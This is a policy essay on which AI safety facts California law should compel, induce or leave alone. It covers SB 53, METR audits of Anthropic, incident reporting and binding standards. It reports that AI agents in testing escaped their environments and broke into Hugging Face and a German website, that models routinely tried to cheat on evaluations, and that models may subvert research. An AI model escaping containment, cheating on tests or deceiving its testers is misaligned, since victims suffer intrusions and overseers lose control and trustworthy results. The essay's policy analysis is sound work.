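The fines are also too small to matter much by themselves. Suppose delaying a model for a month to fix a problem would cost a developer $20 million, and concealing the problem would carry a 10% chance of a fine. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make concealment unprofitable. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide revenue, which exceeds $200 million only for companies with more than about $7 billion in revenue.

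Investors got a plainer statement about Anthropic's acceleration than readers of the August report did. In early November the company told them in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it told them that it had. Anthropic may have been more candid with investors because it could have to pay them damages if it misled them. But its models had also improved since August, and METR's findings came out between the two statements, so the filings are only weak evidence that penalties make companies more candid.

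Heavier fines could make box-ticking worse. A lawyer worried about a $200 million penalty will take out every sentence that might prove false, starting with the specific ones. Penalties work better when the law requires developers to disclose specific facts, such as whether they ran a particular test, because they can't answer such questions vaguely.

### Independent audits and who pays for them

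An auditor can see what the developer left out. METR found the difference between the two versions of the August report because it had read both. Its criticism of the February report also had an effect, as METR (2026) wrote a second review to account for the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

The terms of an audit determine how much it can achieve, and they have varied even among METR's audits of one company, Anthropic. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed whether the model could do AI research. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims.

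| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten working days with the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the final wording |
| Misalignment review (October) | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment (November) | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

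Of METR's projects, the one that gave it the most access also had the most redactions. That makes sense, because an evaluator that sees only a company's written argument learns few trade secrets, so the company has little to redact. Lawmakers therefore can't judge an audit by how little the developer redacted.

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors from 2028. The fee can't depend on the findings, but the auditor will still want next year's contract. METR avoids this pressure by taking no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the November assessment. It still depends on the company's goodwill, since Anthropic could have refused it access. A regulator could remove both problems by collecting a levy from all large developers, choosing each company's auditor and requiring the company to cooperate. The regulator might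 choose auditors badly or give in to political pressure, but it wouldn't depend on developers for contracts.

Auditing looks affordable. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks. If auditors examined six developers on four kinds of risk each year, and each of those 24 examinations took as long, they would need about 14 full-time specialists. Finding 14 who are independent may be harder than paying them. Of the people who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

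An auditor who checks only procedure can't object to a framework for being weak, but could still make a vague one clearer. An auditor who had to certify GPT-5.3-Codex before its release would have asked OpenAI what its safeguards clause meant, and OpenAI would have had to answer before it faced any accusation.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may know about a hidden theft or an abandoned test that no outside reader could detect. SB 53 therefore protects certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Large developers must also give these staff a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

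*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) calls this whistleblower protection relatively good and treats improving it as a low priority. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found a falsified result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell's concern seems stronger, because a company that wanted to hide something would try to keep it from the safety staff.

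Even broad whistleblower protection would do more to prevent concealment than to prevent box-ticking, because box-ticking is lawful. An employee who complains that the transparency report is uninformative has no violation to report.

### Standard formats

A standard format makes a missing answer easy to spot. For a test of dangerous capabilities, a form could have fields for which version of the model the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many hours experts spent on the test, and what score would have triggered further action. The European Commission already has a template for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI has called for common global standards for these reports.

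The method has to be standard too, because a company free to choose its own could truthfully publish whichever number suited it. For example, METR found that progress since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate when it counted only Anthropic's models, but at 1.4 times when it included other developers' models.

A bad form, though, makes box-ticking standard practice. According to LawAI, a developer reporting an incident under SB 53 only has to state when it happened, why it qualifies as an incident and whether the model was in internal use, and briefly describe what happened. A developer could report another incident like the Hugging Face one in two sentences. LawAI also notes that follow-up reports are optional and that the act doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation. A form works better when it starts an inquiry and the people who receive it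 can ask what happened next.

### Expiry dates

Lawmakers usually add disclosure requirements faster than they remove them, which is why a mortgage can involve 50 forms. They could instead make each requirement expire after a set period, perhaps three years, unless a regulator showed that someone had used the information. For example, an official might have used it to question a developer, or an evaluator to design a better test.

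AI safety disclosure could easily become box-ticking because AI tests become outdated quickly. If a law had named the tests that Anthropic's models have since saturated, developers would still have to run them and file the results. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but it doesn't have to check whether anybody reads the documents.

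There is little direct evidence on how well expiry dates would work, and they could end rules that are still useful. A duty to report stolen model weights, for example, might go unused for ten years and still be worth keeping. Preparing a document can also make a developer more careful even if nobody reads it, so counting readers would miss some of its value. Each renewal would also give the industry another chance to lobby against the rule. It would be safer to let a particular test or form expire while keeping the underlying duty.

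### California's next steps

California has begun to regulate AI auditors before requiring developers to hire them. AB 1405, now law, creates a register from 2029 for everyone who audits AI systems, with standards for their independence and reporting. The register could keep out auditors with conflicts of interest, but neither AB 1405 nor SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for approving auditors, requires any developer to have an audit.

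Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, of 18 September 2026, could lead to stronger rules. According to Moses, it told state agencies to speed up the audit laws and to make recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors who work inside the companies, emergency shutdown, and wider incident reporting. The agencies must also propose a new definition of critical safety incident that covers events like the Hugging Face breach. Their recommendations were due on 16 November, and Moses was then still waiting for the state to publish them.

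Besides the wider definition of an incident, LawAI's recommendations for the same exercise would give the Office of Emergency Services the power to compel records and testimony, examine a developer's systems with outside experts, and publish what it finds. Large developers would have to send the state a risk report every quarter, including any finding that a model had reached or was likely to reach a dangerous capability. They would also have to send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the last reported level. These powers would provide much of the checking that SB 53 lacks, and officials could use them to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld from Byrne's committee.

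California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and taking effect sooner generally requires a two-thirds vote. If legislators made audits compulsory in 2027, the requirement would normally begin in January 2028, a year before the register of auditors opens.

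## Which AI safety facts to compel, which to induce and which to leave alone

A legislator can decide whether to compel disclosure of an AI safety fact, induce it or leave it alone by asking six questions. No court or statute uses them as a test. They draw on the economics of voluntary disclosure, the theory of penalty defaults and the evidence on failed mandates. Someone who weighed that material differently might drop a question or change the order.

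1. Could the fact change a decision that someone is able to make? If not, leave it alone.
2. Would developers volunteer it, including those with bad news? If so, a standard format is enough.
3. Does the developer already hold it? If not, a duty to reveal it produces nothing and may reward the developer for not looking.
4. Can anyone check it? If not, ask for something close to it that people can check, such as a record instead of an opinion.
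5. Would publication cause harm? If so, send the details to fewer people.
6. Would a penalty default draw it out at lower cost? If so, use one instead of a mandate.

Policymakers save work by asking early whether anyone can use the fact and whether developers would volunteer it, because either answer can end the inquiry before anyone designs a form or hires an auditor. They can consider the danger of publication later, because it is usually a reason to limit who receives a fact and only rarely a reason to let the developer withhold it.

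### Serious incidents

Incidents are the easiest case. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim had an obvious use for the facts. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Until OpenAI made that connection, Hugging Face had nobody to ask whether more agents were coming or what they were trying to do. Other developers could use the facts too, since their test environments might have the same weaknesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

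Companies volunteered news of these incidents, none of which triggered SB 53, but they don't always do so. According to Mission Local, a local news site, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, and the incident became public only when Reuters reported it months later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) add in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Companies probably take this into account when deciding whether to disclose an incident.

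Developers usually have the facts already, but they may have to look for them, so a duty to report must come with a duty to monitor. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, well before the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can check an incident report against the victim's records and, if they can get them, the developer's logs. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards or its response had worked. A state agency with the power to demand records would not have had to accept those terms.

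The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so publishing every detail at once could have helped other attackers. That is a reason to tell the government first and the public after the flaw is fixed. A penalty default would not help, because nobody could tell when to apply it.

The law should therefore compel developers to report serious incidents, but defining them is harder. At a hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. One obstacle is that a model's deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that officials need the report to work out whether the risk has risen. They would make developers report whatever is most likely to change people's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour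 or a security failure. That standard describes the purpose of reporting well, but it would be hard to enforce because a developer could say it had expected the behaviour. A list of events, such as LawAI's, is easier to apply.

A broad definition is practical if the first report is short. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where a rapid report would interfere with the repair, a company should send a simple notice first and a fuller account later. Suppose developers file 100 notices a year, each taking two hours, and ten of them lead to full reports that take 200 hours each. Developers would spend 2,200 hours in total, a little more than one person's working year. Full reports on all 100 incidents would take 20,000 hours.

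A full report should let readers judge how alarming the incident was. For the Hugging Face attack, they would want to know what instructions the agents had, how hard the test environment was to escape, which safeguards OpenAI had turned off and how long the company took to notice. The escape is mainly a warning about OpenAI's procedures if the test environment was badly built, but a warning about what the models can do if it was built well.

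Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents that involve models below the computing threshold, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If such a model broke into a company's servers, the amount of computing power used to train it would matter little to the company.

### How far AI is speeding up research

Research acceleration is a much harder case. It matters because governments plan around the pace of AI progress. If AI doubles that pace, a safety framework that a company reviews yearly can become as outdated between reviews as one reviewed every two years used to.

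Officials may soon need the figures to set legal limits. In December 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator, Josh Becker, introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). It would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). To do that sensibly, it would need to know how much of the developers' research AI already does.

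Developers volunteer some of this information, but the figures they choose can mislead. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* cites a statement by Anthropic that its Mythos Preview model made staff four times as productive on average. That does not necessarily make research four times as fast. Suppose a project takes 12 months, with eight spent on work that AI makes four times faster and four spent waiting for experiments to run. AI cuts the eight months to two, so the project takes six months, which is only twice as fast.

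Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and what effects this has. They expect companies to share good results on tests of research ability, because these help with marketing and recruiting, but say companies could omit weak ones. Their list therefore includes less flattering facts, such as how often AI-written code has defects and how much of it humans check.

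A company already has the data for some of these measures, such as how many researchers it employs, but would have to do new work for others, such as tracking how researchers spend their time. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, and they name four measures as good candidates, though each could mislead on its own.

| Measure | What an increase could mean | What else could explain it |
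|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes research decisions | People are handing over control | Staff interpret the survey differently |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Models are less trustworthy | The company catches more attempts |
| Share of computing power spent running models internally | AI does more of the research | The company has moved other work onto its models |
| Computing as a share of research spending | AI is replacing staff | Chips cost more |

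For example, a developer that spends $2 billion on research staff and $2 billion on computing has a computing share of 50%. If chip prices doubled and it bought the same amount of computing, the share would rise to 67% without any more automation. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work also increase, there is reason to worry regardless of chip prices.

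Few outsiders can check any of this. METR spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and still gave a very wide range for the acceleration. A law should therefore require companies to disclose the figures and how they calculated them, as well as whether they think they have crossed a threshold.

Publishing each company's figures could push its rivals to speed up. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect totals for the whole industry, but a total can hide a company that is far above the rest. If four developers each devote 20% of their computing power to automated research and a fifth devotes 70%, the average is 30%, the same as if all five devoted 30%. The regulator therefore needs each company's figure, though the average could be enough for the public.

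The overall estimate is less sensitive than the evidence behind it. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion that its progress had roughly doubled, so other developers would struggle to argue that publishing a similar estimate would ruin them. But an estimate is partly an opinion, and American courts are more willing to let a state compel companies to disclose facts than opinions. The state could therefore compel developers to report the four measures confidentially and induce them to publish an estimate with its range.

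A penalty default could provide the inducement. The regulator could presume that every large developer has at least doubled its pace of research, and require each one to let an outside evaluator work inside the company until it publishes good evidence to the contrary. A developer that had barely automated its research could fairly easily publish that evidence. If a developer had automated most of its research, the evaluator would already be inside the company and could publish the estimate. Developers would also have a reason to find better measures than the four in the table.

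A cap on computing power would make honest figures harder to get. Under a 20% cap, a developer using 30% could relabel a third of that work as product testing and report 20%. The California bill would require independent verification of monthly safety reports, but the verifiers would have to look at the work itself to catch this.

### Six other facts

The case for mandatory disclosure is nearly as clear for departures from a developer's own safety framework as it is for incidents. The developer knows when it has skipped a safeguard it promised, and can usually say so without helping criminals. It is unlikely to volunteer this, since it could face a fine. The law should make it publish the departure and its reasons before the model's release. A developer that keeps its promises would have nothing to file. The main danger is that developers will respond to the rule by promising less.

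Dangerous-capability results can change a developer's decisions as well as a government's. When OpenAI found that its Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, it paused some internal work on the model, according to Fortune (2026). It also announced the finding, which suggests that developers can publish such results without explaining how to carry out an attack. But most of the companies in the 2025 Transparency Index did not publish them when they released their models. The law should compel developers to publish the results they have and to give the sensitive details only to the regulator. Because this requirement could discourage testing, the law should also restrict untested models as though they were dangerous.

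A score means little unless readers know how the developer got it, so developers should report basic test details with every result, such as the model version and the hours experts spent testing it. They should share the complete protocol only with evaluators, in confidence, because publishing it might help someone make a pathogen. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score too well. Governments can induce developers to use common test methods by paying to develop those methods.

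Disclosure of misbehaviour found in testing, such as a model cheating or deceiving its testers, should be encouraged rather than mandated. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and developers could learn from one another's examples. But a duty to publish every case would embarrass the companies that look hardest for misbehaviour. A neutral body could instead collect cases without naming the developers, and the law could stop officials from using those reports as evidence against the developers. Misbehaviour that affects somebody outside the company should count as an incident that the developer has to report. The weakness of voluntary sharing is that the developer with the worst-behaved models may share nothing.

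The law should compel companies to report confidentially on how they use their unreleased models, because outsiders can't see this use and a regulator could act on the information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* favours a regular standalone report over a section in each system card, because a company may use a model for months of research unrelated to any particular release. If little has changed since the last report, the new one could mostly say so. According to the paper, most of the cost would probably come at the start, when a company has to list its internal models. The paper also acknowledges that companies might treat a list of suggested disclosures as the most they need to disclose.

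The exact amount of training compute is the best candidate for leaving alone. Developers seldom disclose it voluntarily, but that justifies a mandate only if somebody needs the figure. A hospital chooses a model for what it can do, and is unlikely to choose differently after learning that training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁶. Rivals would probably learn the most from the exact number. The regulator needs to know which models the law covers, so developers should have to tell it whether each model is above the threshold.

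### What developers can collect and officials can check

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, offers two questions for checking these verdicts: whether a regulated company can collect the information a law demands, and whether a government agency has the skill to ask for the right facts and verify them.

They doubt that developers can reliably predict a system's effects before anyone uses it. Most of the verdicts avoid this problem because they concern records of what a developer did or measured. The estimate of research acceleration is the main exception, which is another reason to encourage its disclosure rather than compel it.

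Guha and colleagues also think facts about how a system performs are usually more useful than facts about how it was built. Meta trained a language model, Galactica, on carefully selected scientific papers, and it still produced false science. Someone who knew only about the training data might have trusted it. This supports publishing test results and leaving the training compute figure alone.

Unclear definitions can leave disclosures incomplete, so the regulator should define its terms before it asks for the first report. In 2020 an executive order told American federal agencies to list the ways they used AI. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published a list, and Customs and Border Protection did not count its facial scanning as AI. A developer could be just as selective about internal use, perhaps by deciding that a model that writes most of an experiment's code is only "assisting"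 with research.

Checking disclosures is expensive when there are many companies to check. Guha and colleagues recount that American food labels are detailed, but inspections declined and the accuracy of about 500,000 labels came to depend largely on the food industry. Frontier AI would be easier to check in this respect, because officials would have only a handful of large developers to watch. But they would need different skills, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. Confidential reports on internal models are therefore worth compelling only if a government can hire people to read them or pay an outside evaluator.

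The feasibility check leaves the eight verdicts standing, though some look much sturdier than others.

| Fact | Verdict | Recipient | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Compel | Government at once, the public after repairs | Which events count |
| Departures from the developer's framework | Compel, before release | The public | Developers may promise less |
| Dangerous-capability results | Compel existing results; restrict untested models | The public for findings, the regulator for details | How hard the developer tried |
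| Test methods | Compel the basics; induce common methods | The public for basics, evaluators for full protocols | A weak test can look adequate |
| Misbehaviour found in testing | Induce | Researchers and other developers | The worst developers may stay silent |
| Use of unreleased models | Compel | The regulator, with a short public summary | Few outsiders can check |
| Research acceleration | Compel four rough measures; induce an estimate | The regulator for measures, the public for the estimate | The measures can mislead |
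| Training compute | Leave the exact figure alone | The regulator learns only whether the model is above the threshold | A cap on computing would require exact figures |

### The case for starting with transparency

These verdicts all assume that disclosure is worth having, but people disagree about how much it can achieve. Its supporters emphasise how fast the technology changes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way out of the evidence dilemma because it should produce evidence for later rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly favours disclosure over technical requirements and approval before release, because the field has no agreed standards for dangerous behaviour. Disclosure also requires less political agreement. As Guha and colleagues observe, lawmakers who can't agree to ban police use of facial recognition may still agree that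 the police should reveal when they use it.

Early alarm can be wrong. In 2010, after scientists created a cell with a synthetic genome, some people called for restricting access to the know-how because amateurs might build bioweapons. Guha and colleagues report that most of the amateurs were still learning the basics.

Supporters would have to show that disclosure laws produce evidence soon enough to improve the rules. The Hugging Face attack led quickly to new proposals in California, but the evidence came from the victim, OpenAI's voluntary statements and investigators whom OpenAI had let in. A law meant to produce evidence should at least show whether it is being followed, but at the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

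The supporters' case also depends on early harms being small enough to learn from. Hugging Face recovered from the break-in, and other companies could learn from it. Learning the same way from a pandemic would involve far more harm.

### The case that SB 53 is too weak

Many critics of SB 53 accept disclosure but want more of it, or want someone to check it. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI complains that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Governor Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough." OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law.

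These critics have to name something important that SB 53 missed and a stronger law would have caught. They can easily do so for incidents. For audits, METR found that Anthropic's public report understated its acceleration, which is good evidence that an outside reader can catch what the public would miss.

Stanford Law School's paper objects that disclosure laws require companies to describe their safety practices but not to prove that they work. It says that such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl, and notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash. But the crash might have been worse without disclosure. To show that disclosure achieved nothing, the paper would need to compare similar companies or countries with different disclosure rules.

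### The case for binding standards

The strongest official support for binding rules came on 18 November 2026, in recommendations to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement.

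Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill would have required annual audits and a way to shut models down. An audit just before release would not have been enough, because the main attacker was an internal model. The November recommendations address this by starting the tests during training.

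Supporters of binding standards would have to show that the tests separate dangerous models from safe ones well enough to justify blocking a release. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which five are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also fails 20% of the safe ones. The state would block 23 models, only four of them dangerous, and one dangerous model would get through. If each wrongly blocked model cost society $50 million, the 19 mistakes would cost $950 million. Blocking would be worthwhile if releasing each of the four dangerous models would have caused more than about $240 million in expected harm.

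A one in four chance of a $1 billion disaster would be enough to justify binding standards, as would a one in 4,000 chance of a $1 trillion pandemic. Someone who takes such pandemics seriously can therefore support binding standards even with fairly poor tests, while someone who thinks the chance of one is closer to one in a million will want much better tests first. Better disclosure of how often tests miss dangers or raise false alarms could narrow this disagreement.

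Supporters of binding rules reply that waiting for good tests may take a long time, because a developer has little reason to improve a test that can only delay its product. A developer that had to pass the test before releasing its model would have a reason to help develop one that gave fewer false alarms. The state would still have to make sure that the new test caught as many dangerous models as the old one.

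The two camps disagree less than their arguments suggest. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter," and the November recommendations would expand incident reporting alongside the new powers. A state that can order a shutdown still needs to know which model to shut down, and if the model has not been released outside the company, the developer may be the only one who can identify it.
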